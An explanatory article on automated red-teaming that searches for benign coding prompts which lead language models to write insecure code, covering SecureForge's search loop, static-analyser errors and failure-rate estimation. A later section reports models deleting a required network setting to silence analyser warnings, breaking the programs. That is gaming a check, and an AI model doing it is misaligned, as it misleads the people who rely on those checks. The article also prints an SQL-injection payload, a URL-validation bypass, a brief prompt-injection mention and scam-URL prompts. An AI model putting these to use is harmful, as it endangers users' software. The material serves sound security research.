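# Automated search for prompts that make language models write unsafe code

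## Background: unsafe code, prompts and red-teaming

Language models sometimes write code with security flaws, and the wording of a request affects how often they do. Automated search tests these models by looking for requests that lead to unsafe code. A program starts from a coding request, changes the wording, has the model write code for each version, checks that code for known flaws, and uses the result to choose which wording to try next. The search produces a set of requests that lead to unsafe code and, in some designs, an estimate of how often they do so.

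### How a model turns a prompt into code

A prompt is the text a user gives to a model. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the program is complete. The probabilities come from training on large amounts of text and code, including public code with flaws in it. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, pointed out that the model therefore produces the code that best fits what came before, which is not necessarily the safest, and that details of the prompt unrelated to the task can change the quality of the result. Newer models are further trained to follow instructions, but they still write one token at a time.

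Language models usually pick each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1.0 it draws tokens with the probabilities it has computed. One different token early on, such as the name of another library, can lead to a very different program. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, generated three answers at temperature 0 for each of 324 combinations of model and task, and the test results differed in only two cases. At temperature 0.8 they drew ten answers per prompt because a single answer was too unstable to rely on. Even five answers can miss a problem, since a prompt that gives unsafe code one time in five will still give five safe programs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

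### Weaknesses and SQL injection

A weakness is a type of security flaw in software. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a numbered catalogue of them, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The entries form a tree that runs from broad categories to specific variants, so one line of code can fall under several numbers. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a shopping-list program that asks how many items the user wants and reserves that much memory without checking the number. This is improper input validation (CWE-20) and, more specifically, memory allocation with an excessive size value (CWE-789).

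SQL injection, CWE-89, is among the best known. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that removes an email address from a mailing list. The model might write the central line in either of these ways:

```python
# unsafe: the address becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

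# safe: the address goes to the database separately, as a parameter
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

Both lines work for an ordinary address. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the email field, the condition in the string-built command becomes true for every row, and the database deletes all the subscriptions. With the parameterised query, the database treats the same input as a value and looks for a subscriber with that address.

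A test that uses only ordinary addresses passes both versions, which is how such flaws get into finished software. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models of early 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to write secure production code. On average, a static analyser, which looks for known flaw patterns in code without running it, found a weakness in 23% of the programs. In 12.7% of cases, the code had a weakness and still passed its functional tests.

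"Unsafe" here describes the code itself. Pearce and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if it definitely contained the weakness being tested for. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit the weakness in practice or whether the program worked correctly.

### Copilot in 2021 and the hand-written test prompt

Pearce and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of its kind. They tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that completes code as a programmer types, which was then in technical preview. They prepared 89 scenarios, each an incomplete program with comments, function names and some surrounding code, in which a naive completion could introduce a particular weakness. They requested up to 25 completions per scenario and checked them only for the targeted weakness, using the static analyser CodeQL where possible and manual inspection elsewhere.

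About 40% of the 1,689 valid programs were vulnerable, but the rate depended heavily on the task. It was 44% across the 54 scenarios covering 18 common weaknesses in C and Python, and 28% across 18 scenarios in the hardware language Verilog. Among the common weaknesses, 60% of the programs at risk of path traversal (using a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder) were vulnerable, compared with 19% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's input without neutralising it.

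The remaining 17 scenarios were versions of one SQL-injection task, much like the mailing-list example above. Some of the changes altered nothing about what the function had to do:

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| "Delete" in place of "remove" in a comment | 9 of 25 |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 |
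| Misspellings throughout the file | 13 of 23 |
| A safe database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| An unsafe database function added above | 17 of 18 |

Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. That is right for most of the table, where chance could easily produce 6 in one set of 25 and 10 in another. But the last two rows differ by far more than chance would explain, because Copilot imitated the code next to the gap.

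The product behind the 40% figure has long since changed, but language models still write unsafe code. Sternfeld and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Schreiber and Tippe, who found rates between 9.8% and 42.1% depending on the model and the weakness. Researchers also still use the same method, in which a person picks a weakness, writes a task where it could arise, and counts how often it does.

Later experiments on wording used far more prompts. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed one phrase or clause at a time from 150 coding prompts and tested three open models on the resulting 12,960 variants across C, Java and Python. Removing phrases that expressed guards, qualifiers or links between concepts was associated with more insecure code. Such deletions can also remove part of the specification, so the experiment measures somewhat more than phrasing.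 *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) compares prompts at four levels of quality on ten models. From the best-formed prompts to the worst, the rate of improper handling of exceptional conditions (CWE-703) rose from 23% to 59%, while the rate of protection mechanism failure (CWE-693) rose only from 32% to 38%.

Sternfeld and colleagues made the smallest edits. In one request for a function that unpacks an archive, they changed a single character, turning "otherwise," into "otherwiseV". DeepSeek-Coder 33B then left out the check that had kept files from being written outside the destination folder. Other edits of this size made unsafe code safe, but overall the edits did more harm than good. The main experiments covered open models of 30 to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a typing error can affect the strongest current models.

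### Manual and automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. It is manual if people write the inputs and automated if a program does. By this definition, the Copilot study was manual red-teaming because people wrote every scenario. They also had to request each set of completions themselves, although software did much of the checking.

A red team can test for two different situations. In one, an attacker manipulates the prompt, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. In the other, an ordinary user asks for ordinary code, and the wording happens to lead the model to write unsafe code. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise lists models generating insecure code and models being open to attack and manipulation as separate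 risks. One successful prompt is enough for an attacker, however strange it looks, but the risk in ordinary use depends on how often users' actual requests produce unsafe code.

A benign prompt is a request that neither asks for a flaw nor mentions one. The following sections examine a search among benign prompts. Sternfeld and colleagues could fairly call their typing errors ordinary use, because they chose them at random, without knowing which would do damage. The search, however, keeps prompts because they do damage. Users could write the prompts it finds, but the search does not show whether they do.

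Einstein and colleagues found that prompts from which they had removed any mention of vulnerabilities led to unsafe code more often than prompts generated directly from descriptions of weaknesses. They suggest that safety training has made models respond cautiously to malicious requests but has not covered unintended harm. Another, simpler reason may be that naming a flaw in a prompt makes the model more likely to avoid it.

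### Three questions, and the notation for them

A claim that a model "writes unsafe code" can answer any of three questions:

- Does a failing prompt exist?
- How often does a given prompt fail?
- How often will users meet failures?

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation make similar distinctions. An introduction to black-box safety validation from the Stanford AI Lab lists three tasks: falsification, which means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail; finding the most likely such sequence; and estimating the probability of failure, given a model of how likely each disturbance is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes the same tasks. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and estimating failure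 probability as distinct techniques. Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on both, is also an author of *SecureForge*. Language models complicate these tasks because the same prompt can produce safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on the next, so even a single prompt has a failure rate.

The failure probability of a prompt, **p_fail(x)**, is the chance that one rollout for prompt x is unsafe. It is specific to a model, a set of standing instructions, a temperature and a method of checking, and it can change if any of these does. A failing prompt exists if p_fail(x) is above zero for some x, and a single unsafe rollout is enough to show this, provided the check is right.

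What users meet depends also on what they ask. Let **p_user(x)** be the chance that a request from a user is prompt x. The overall failure rate, **P(F)**, is then the sum over all prompts of the chance that a user sends the prompt times the chance that it fails:

P(F) = Σₓ p_user(x) · p_fail(x)

The last quantity describes the requests behind the failures. Of all the cases that ended in unsafe code, the share that began with prompt x is

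p(x | F) = p_user(x) · p_fail(x) / P(F)

This is the failure distribution. A made-up case with only three possible prompts shows how far these numbers can diverge:

| Prompt | Share of requests, p_user(x) | Failure probability, p_fail(x) | Product | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% | 16% |
| B | 29% | 10% | 2.9% | 64% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 20% |

The overall failure rate is the sum of the products, 4.5%. A search for the worst prompt would find C, which accounts for only a fifth of the failures. A test set containing each prompt once would give an average failure rate of 34%, more than seven times the rate users experience.

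Real test sets have this problem. The 40% for Copilot and the 23% in *SecureForge* both come from prompts built around known weaknesses, so neither is an estimate of P(F). Einstein and colleagues used 203 tasks drawn from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, which are closer to what users experience. In 22 of these tasks (11%), the changes to the code introduced at least one new problem flagged by the static analyser. That figure covers only Python tasks from one collection of sessions. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are too many possible prompts to list and p_user(x) is unknown for nearly all of them.

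### RedCodeGen, SecureForge and the search loop

The tool behind *SecureForge* began in 2025 as *RedCodeGen*, from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. In the first release, a language model read the description of a weakness and wrote a realistic coding task, using the human-written prompts of Pearce and colleagues as examples. The model under test then wrote code for the task several times, and CodeQL checked the results. The laboratory added search in version 0.2.0, with a command called "amplify". It starts from a task that has already led to unsafe code and explores rephrased versions by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The tool was later renamed SecureForge, and the May 2026 paper added a stage that uses the prompts that led to unsafe code to write safer standing instructions for the model.

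The search itself is a short loop:

1. **Start** from a seed prompt, a request that has already produced unsafe code.
2. **Edit** it. In SecureForge a language model writes a new task that calls for the same skills and libraries. The edited prompt is the proposal.
3. **Generate** code for the proposal with the model under test, over several rollouts.
4. **Check** every rollout with the detector, the automatic test that marks it as safe or unsafe, and estimate p_fail for the proposal from the counts.
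5. **Accept or reject** the proposal by comparing it with the current prompt. An accepted proposal becomes the current prompt; after a rejection the current prompt stays in place.
6. **Repeat** from the edit, and keep a record of the prompts along the way.

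## How unsafe code is detected, and how often one prompt produces it

The detector's verdicts and the estimate of p_fail(x) based on them both introduce errors into the search loop. Detectors miss some weaknesses and flag some safe code, and the estimate is noisy because the search can run only a handful of rollouts per prompt.

### One rollout through SecureForge's detector

Suppose the model under test has just answered the request for a function that removes an email address from a mailing list. Its answer contains the code, some formatting marks and perhaps a paragraph of explanation. Einstein and colleagues turn such an answer into a verdict in four steps:

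1. A script strips away the formatting and the explanation and keeps the code as a single file.
2. Semgrep, a static analyser, compares the file with its Community rules for Python.
3. If any rule matches, the rollout counts as a failure. If none does, it counts as a success.
4. Semgrep's own mapping from rules to CWE numbers supplies the type of weakness.

Einstein and colleagues show in the documentation that the tool records the name of the rule, a message and a line number for a failure, for example SQL injection on line 12.

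A Semgrep rule is a template for a piece of code. A rule against SQL injection might match every call to `execute` whose argument joins strings with `+`. It would flag the unsafe version of the mailing-list function but not the parameterised one. Such checks are very fast. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Semgrep and a similar tool, Bandit, over 1,355 Python files in 77 seconds.

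CodeQL, the alternative detector in SecureForge, turns source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026). These graphs record which values feed into which others. A query then searches for a path from a point where outside input enters, such as a web form, to a dangerous operation, such as running a database command. CodeQL can therefore follow the email address through several functions, which a template for one line cannot. But the query has to recognise the point of entry, and the file may not have one if a rollout contains only the function and not the web form that supplies the address.

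SecureForge counts code as a failure if it triggers any rule, whereas the Copilot study checked for one targeted weakness per scenario. Code for a task about file paths can therefore fail in SecureForge because of how it starts a web server. Checking every rule catches flaws that nobody planned for, but each additional rule can also raise false alarms.

### Weaknesses that static analysers miss

Static analysers are good at finding dangerous code that is present, such as a database command built from strings. But *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves nothing for a rule to match. In log injection (CWE-117), for example, a program writes a visitor's text into its log without removing the line breaks, so an attacker can add forged entries. A simple template that matches the logging call would also flag every harmless log message.

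Even where a rule exists, it may cover only some versions of the flaw. One CodeQL rule targets programs that check a web address by looking for a permitted name inside it. Such a check is unsafe because an address like `example.com.attacker.net` also contains the permitted name `example.com`. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives two insecure versions of the check that the rule catches, two slightly different insecure versions that it misses, and a secure version that it wrongly flags.

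How much the analysers miss depends on the tasks. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by three open models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of tasks with security tests that run the code, 62% to 87% of each model's working programs failed at least one test, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that failed. On another set, RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but RiskyPy's tasks were selected because analysers flag their solutions.

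SecureForge's prompts are more like RiskyPy's, since Einstein and colleagues kept only those for which Semgrep had flagged at least one rollout. The detector may therefore miss little on these prompts. However, the collection excludes requests that lead only to weaknesses outside Semgrep's rules, because the first filter removes them.

Pourleyli and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in the 654 files that Semgrep and Bandit had both passed. A language model suggested possible flaws, and an agent based on the same model wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. The agent confirmed an exploitable flaw in 83 files, or 12.7%. The confirmed flaws included some types that neither analyser had reported in any of the 1,355 files, such as predictable random number generators (CWE-338), password hashes that are too quick to compute (CWE-916) and missing authorisation (CWE-862).

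The 12.7% figure is a poor guide to ordinary code because most of the files came from collections of deliberately risky or vulnerable programs. One of these, RedCode, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws. In SecurityEval, the collection closest to normal coding tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. The agent may also have repeated its own mistakes, since the same model both suggested the flaws and tested them. The list of types is more useful than the percentage, because if a prompt leads to a weakness that no rule covers, the search will score that prompt as safe however often the model writes the flaw.

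### Safe code that static analysers flag

False alarms often come from caution. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), analysers tend to assume that every path through a program is possible, so that they miss fewer flaws. In its example, a program puts user input into a list and then uses a different value from that list in a database command. CodeQL reports SQL injection because it does not track the list in enough detail to tell the two values apart.

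Other alarms are triggered by code that the task requires. Semgrep warns when a web application listens on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from every network the machine is on. That can expose a program meant only for its developer. But an application inside a container usually has to listen on this address to be reachable from outside, and BaxBench, a set of tasks for web back ends, requires it. Lunghi and colleagues tested the working BaxBench applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They found that 38.6% of those the analysers flagged were open to attack, compared with 41.0% of all of them, so a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

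Exploitability is a stricter standard than most analysers are designed to meet. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static security analysers and found that only 11.8% are claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability. The other findings can still be correct, because code can contain a weakness that no attacker can reach. So a failure in SecureForge is evidence of a bad pattern in the code, but much weaker evidence of a usable attack.

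### A manual check of 1,080 programs

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. The programs were ten answers to each of 108 tasks, and each task targeted one weakness. GPT-4o criticised and revised every answer before submitting it. One reviewer checked all the programs for the targeted weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

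The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%.

| | Semgrep | CodeQL | Both tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vulnerable programs flagged | 54% | 34% | 30% |
| Share of flagged programs that were vulnerable | 52% | 67% | 76% |

Semgrep's overall rate is almost exactly right, but only because its errors cancel out. Going by the figures, it raises about 200 false alarms and misses a similar number of vulnerabilities. This cancellation would help a study that reports only the average rate, but not a search, which acts on the verdict for each program.

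Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep's verdicts matched the reviewers' for 65% of the programs and CodeQL's for 61%. However, the rates in the table, combined with the share of programs each tool flagged, imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL. It is therefore unclear which tool was more accurate, but on either set of figures roughly a third of the verdicts were wrong. Calling every program secure would have been right 61% of the time.

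Both tools passed one program with a subtle flaw. The program was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, and it checked each address against a text pattern. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` could pass the check, but a browser would treat "example.com" as a user name and go to evil.com. GPT-4o repeatedly offered this code as secure.

These error rates may not apply to SecureForge. GPT-4o's revisions may have removed the obvious flaws, which are the easiest for an analyser to find. SecureForge also counts any finding, but the reviewers judged only the targeted weakness, so nobody knows how many of the tools' other findings were correct.

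People also disagree more when the question is broader. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experts whether each of 50 RiskyPy programs contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. The experts agreed on 33 programs. One judged 30 secure and the other 17. A manual check of SecureForge's findings would therefore need a narrow question, such as whether the flaw named by the rule is present.

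### How a search collects the detector's errors

A detector's mistakes do more damage in a search than in a survey, because the search keeps prompts on the strength of its verdicts. The search never observes p_fail(x). It observes how often the detector flags a rollout, which depends on three quantities:

p_flag(x) = p_fail(x) · d(x) + (1 − p_fail(x)) · a(x)

Here d(x) is the chance that the detector flags an unsafe rollout for prompt x, and a(x) is the chance that it flags a safe one. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, Semgrep's averages were about 54% and 31%, but both can vary widely from prompt to prompt. Take two invented cases:

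| Prompt | p_fail(x) | d(x) | a(x) | p_flag(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset that uses a weak random number generator | 80% | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Web service that has to run in a container | 0% | – | 90% | 90% |

A search for high failure rates would abandon the password-reset prompt and keep the web service prompt, which never produces unsafe code. More rollouts would not correct this, because the same rule matches the same pattern each time. SecureForge's edits keep the libraries, so a false alarm caused by a library can also spread from prompt to prompt.

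Lunghi and colleagues observed a related effect when they compared several methods of improving code with analysers. These methods show a model the analyser's warnings or revise the code until the warnings stop. On RiskyPy, they significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. A separate language-model judge, which the researchers had checked against human experts, confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only two of the 12. On BaxBench, the models removed the required network address in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the warning. This removed the warning but stopped the programs from working.

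These experiments optimised code to avoid warnings, whereas SecureForge looks for prompts that cause them. Both carry the same risk, because selecting on a detector's output also selects for its mistakes. Einstein and colleagues treat static analysis as ground truth and present the lack of human annotation as an advantage. Skipping annotation makes the search less expensive, but leaves it unclear how many of the discovered prompts lead to real weaknesses.

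Researchers could estimate that number by manually reviewing a random sample of the flagged rollouts, or by applying a second detector that wasn't used in the search. The second detector has to differ enough from the first to avoid making the same mistakes. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in their tasks, so both will often raise the same false alarms.

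### CWEval: running the code

CWEval detects unsafe code by running it instead of matching patterns. It contains 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task has a functional test, which checks that the program does its job, and a security test, which runs the program in a way that would expose the targeted weakness. To detect a denial-of-service flaw, for example, the security test measures whether the program finishes within a time limit. For out-of-bounds memory access in C, it uses a tool that reports invalid access while the program runs. Because the security test checks the outcome and not how the code is written, the same test works for every version of a solution.

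Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two reference solutions for each task, including one that passes both tests and one that passes only the functional test. The second proves that the task has a working but insecure answer. The task descriptions never mention security, so they are benign prompts in the sense used here.

The main score, func-sec@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is both functional and secure. If c out of n sampled answers pass both tests, the estimate for one task is

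func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For k = 1 this is simply c/n. The score for one answer is the most relevant to ordinary users, who usually accept the first program they get. A high score at k = 50 shows only that the model can write a secure solution if someone picks it out.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) used CWEval to test 32 models, with 100 answers per task. Among the newest flagship models of seven developers, the share of answers that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). In almost every model, nearly all working answers to the log-injection tasks were insecure. The paper also cites a comparison on GitHub Copilot code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%.

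A security test covers one weakness and only the attacks its author thought of, so a program that passes may still be unsafe. The larger problem for a search is that people have to write each test for a particular task. Sternfeld and colleagues could use CWEval because they changed only a few characters of each prompt, so the original tests still applied. SecureForge's edits produce new tasks, which have no security tests.

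An agent could write attacks for each new program, as in the experiment by Pourleyli and colleagues, but their agent used about 36,000 tokens for each attempt to confirm one suspected flaw. Einstein and colleagues put the token use of their entire procedure at about 50 million per model. That is enough for fewer than 1,400 such attempts, while the search checks tens of thousands of programs. Agents could still verify a sample of the results at the end.

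### Scoring security together with function

If a model answers the mailing-list request with a function that does nothing, Semgrep finds no flaw in it and no attack can succeed against it. The answer would therefore score well on security alone. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives examples of useless code that passes every security check. It also shows that separate scores for security and function do not solve the problem, because a model can do well on both if it writes good code for ordinary tasks and useless code for risky ones.

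Peng and colleagues tested SafeCoder, a method that trains models to write secure code. Its developers had measured security and function on different tasks and reported much better security with no loss of function. On CWEval, which measures both on the same tasks, CodeLlama-7B's share of working answers fell from 31% to 15% after this training, and its share of answers that were both working and secure fell from 14% to 7%.

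The most important results of a search are programs that work but are unsafe. A developer will probably notice and discard a program that does not run, but has no obvious reason to question one that does. SecureForge therefore adds functional tests. For each task, a language model writes unit tests that check the program's output on known inputs. Its instructions ask for at least two or three cases and exclude tests for security. The same tests are used for every rollout of a task, and the model under test is given them in advance so that it does not fail over a mismatched function name.

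Einstein and colleagues checked 50 of these tests by hand to make sure they covered non-trivial behaviour, but do not claim that the tests are exhaustive. The tests replace databases, networks and files with simple stand-ins where necessary. With a stand-in for the database, a test can confirm that the function issues a command, but it cannot show what a malicious address would do to real data. The functional half of the score comes from running the code, while the security half still depends entirely on Semgrep.

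Semgrep flagged 23% of the programs, and nearly half of those failed at least one functional test. But the p_fail that guides the search counts only Semgrep's flags, so the search can move towards prompts whose flawed code does not work. Only the later measurements separate these cases from the more dangerous ones, in which the flawed code works.

### Estimating the failure probability of one prompt

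Once the detector has judged several rollouts, the search needs an estimate of p_fail(x). For open models, researchers can calculate the probability of a given piece of code without sampling. In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues compared 2,422 real pieces of vulnerable code with their corrected versions and found that six open models gave the vulnerable version a higher probability about 92% of the time. However, the corrected versions were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer, and every additional token lowers the probability of a text, so the comparison favours the vulnerable code. The comparison also doesn't show how often a model would write either version in response to a request. To measure that, researchers have to sample rollouts and count how many contain vulnerable code.

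The simplest estimate is the share of rollouts that failed. It works badly for small samples, because a prompt with no failures in five rollouts would get an estimate of exactly zero. Einstein and colleagues use a Beta distribution instead. This is a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, and here it describes how plausible each possible value of p_fail is after the rollouts so far. Its density at a value p is proportional to

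p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

The parameters α and β grow with the number of failures and successes, so the distribution becomes narrower as rollouts accumulate. Its mean and variance are

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

SecureForge keeps sampling rollouts for a prompt until the variance falls below 0.015, then uses the mean as the estimate. *SafeLLM4SE*, a Python toolkit for repeated measurements of this kind, can also stop when its confidence interval is narrow enough or it has used up its token budget.

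The exact numbers depend on the prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the first rollout. Einstein and colleagues define α as the number of failures and β as the number of successes, without mentioning a prior. Taken literally, this definition fails for a prompt whose rollouts are all safe, because the Beta distribution is undefined at α = 0 and the formulas give a mean and variance of zero after a single rollout. The program must therefore add something to the counts or require a minimum number of rollouts.

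A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values of p_fail as equally plausible at the start. It adds one to each count, so that α = failures + 1 and β = successes + 1. This is an assumption about SecureForge, and the worked numbers that follow depend on it. After six safe rollouts, α = 1 and β = 7, which gives

mean = 1/8 = 0.125

variance = (1 × 7) / (8² × 9) ≈ 0.0122

After five, the variance is still about 0.0153, so six is the smallest number that satisfies the rule. Mixed results take longer:

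| Unsafe rollouts | Total when sampling stops | Estimate of p_fail | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The table is symmetrical, so six unsafe rollouts in a row give an estimate of 0.875. No prompt needs more than 14 rollouts, and every estimate falls between 0.125 and 0.875. A prompt that produced no unsafe code scores 0.125 rather than zero. This is useful in a random walk, where a score of zero would rule the prompt out, but the 0.125 comes mostly from the prior. With a prior that adds half a count to each side, sampling would stop after five safe rollouts, with an estimate of 0.083. In the documentation's sample output, one prompt has only four rollouts and another five, which is too few for a uniform prior, but the sample may be only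 illustrative.

Each estimate is coarse. The threshold of 0.015 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. After six safe rollouts, the central 95% of the Beta distribution runs from 0.4% to 41%. After seven safe and seven unsafe rollouts, it runs from 27% to 73%. A prompt that produces unsafe code 10% of the time has a 53% chance of producing six safe rollouts in a row, and it then gets the same score as a prompt that never produces unsafe code. When the search compares two prompts, it may therefore prefer the wrong one by chance.

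Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take about 100 rollouts for a prompt that never fails and about 2,500 for one that fails half the time. With 32 sampling steps from each of 250 seed prompts, SecureForge evaluates about 8,000 proposals per model. At 6 to 14 rollouts each, it already generates 48,000 to 112,000 programs. Rough estimates are reasonable for building a large collection of prompts, but they are a poor basis for claims about any single prompt in it.

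### What stopping on the variance does to the estimate

The stopping rule gives prompts with mixed results more than twice as many rollouts as prompts whose rollouts all have the same result. This keeps the absolute error about the same for all prompts, but the relative error is much larger for prompts that seldom fail. A standard deviation of 0.12 is about a quarter of an estimate of 0.50, but nearly as large as an estimate of 0.125. The rule can therefore separate prompts that usually fail from prompts that usually don't, but it cannot separate a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%, which may be the more important difference among the requests that users actually send.

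Stopping early also lowers the average share of unsafe rollouts. For the prompt that fails 10% of the time, sampling ends if the first six rollouts are all safe, which leaves the share at zero. If one of them is unsafe, sampling continues, and further safe rollouts dilute the failure. Over many repetitions, the plain share therefore averages only 7.7%. The uniform prior has a stronger effect in the opposite direction, pulling the estimate towards one half, so SecureForge's estimate for this prompt would average about 17%.

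In a Bayesian analysis, the Beta distribution remains valid under this stopping rule if the prior was reasonable, because the decision to stop depends only on the rollouts already counted. The uniform prior, however, implies that half of all prompts fail more than half the time. That may be plausible for close variants of a prompt that has already failed, but it is far too pessimistic for ordinary coding requests. Averaging such estimates over many prompts that rarely fail will therefore overstate the overall failure rate.

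A second round of sampling would remove most of these problems. After the search, one could draw a fixed number of new rollouts for each prompt in the collection, or for a random sample of the prompts, and report the share that were unsafe. Fixing the number makes this share correct on average, and using new rollouts removes the bias from keeping prompts whose first few rollouts happened to be unsafe.

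## Starting prompts and the edits made to them

SecureForge starts its search from requests built around known weaknesses, and each of its edits produces a new coding task. Other researchers have made much smaller edits, down to a single character. Their experiments give some idea of how much a prompt's wording matters when the task stays the same.

### How SecureForge makes a seed prompt

Einstein and colleagues begin with the entries in MITRE's catalogue, which include short examples of flawed code. For SQL injection, the procedure might run as follows (the steps are theirs, the details of the task invented):

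1. **Describe the example.** A language model reads the flawed code and describes what it is meant to do, such as finding a customer's orders by product name.
2. **Write a task.** The model turns the description into a realistic, harmless request that uses the same library.
3. **Remove the flaw.** The model deletes any mention of a possible vulnerability and leaves only the coding task.
4. **Name a library.** If one of several suggested libraries suits the task, the model rewrites the request around it.
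5. **Add production wording.** The model adds a phrase such as "ensure input is properly sanitized". Filters then reject prompts that mention a CWE or contain telltale words from the title of the weakness.
6. **Test the prompt.** The model under test answers it ten times at temperature 1.0. The prompt becomes a seed if Semgrep flags any of the answers.

The model that writes the prompts is separate from the model under test. Einstein and colleagues collected 20 prompts for each weakness in the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, for a total of 500 prompts and 5,000 answers. The search starts from half of the prompts, and the other half, written from different catalogue examples, are held out for evaluation.

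In the toolkit's documentation, Einstein and colleagues give a temperature of 0.8 and describe a check for the intended weakness only. In the paper, however, any Semgrep finding counts, so a prompt written for one weakness can qualify when Semgrep finds a different one.

A prompt needed only one flagged answer in ten to qualify as a seed. A prompt that produces flagged answers 5% of the time has a 40% chance of qualifying, and one that produces them 1% of the time has a chance of about 10%. The seeds can therefore range from prompts that nearly always produce flagged answers to prompts that did so once by luck. The held-out prompts were selected the same way, so the 23% rate of unsafe code reported for frontier models comes from prompts that had already produced at least one flagged answer. Prompts built around the same weaknesses but not selected this way would presumably have a lower rate.

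The production wording also makes the seed prompts more careful than many real requests, since someone who wants a quick script is unlikely to ask for sanitised input. If the model still responds to a seed prompt with code vulnerable to SQL injection, it has failed despite a fairly direct hint.

### Why benign prompts failed more often

Einstein and colleagues found that benign prompts fail more often than prompts written directly from CWE descriptions, and they attribute this to safety training that focused on malicious requests. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two sets differ in more than whether they mention a flaw. The benign prompts also contain production wording and often name a library. Naming a library could by itself affect the failure rate, since many Semgrep rules match calls to particular libraries. The way the prompts were selected could also affect it. If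 the benign prompts had already passed the final test, they were included because they fail, and Einstein and colleagues do not say whether the other prompts had to pass it as well.

Safety training probably also doesn't teach models to refuse requests based on CWE descriptions. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) combines eight public collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse malicious requests. A panel of five language models classified 4,748 of the 6,675 prompts as requests for executable software, such as keyloggers and ransomware, and 1,923 as requests for harmful security knowledge. A request for a login page that mentions SQL injection is not a request for malware or for harmful security knowledge. The collection closest to SecureForge's prompts is Scam2Prompt, which has 1,377 innocent-looking requests that lead models to put the addresses of scam websites into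 their code.

If models refused some of the CWE-based requests, the measured rate of unsafe code would be lower, because Semgrep finds no flaw in an answer without code. The functional tests could reveal such refusals, since a refusal fails them.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 Python cryptography tasks, each written in three versions. The insecure version contains bad advice, such as turning off certificate validation for compatibility. The neutral version asks for production-ready code without mentioning security, and the secure version asks for good practice and rules out known mistakes. Each of seven models answered every prompt five times, and GPT-4o checked the code against a fixed list of 58 types of flaw.

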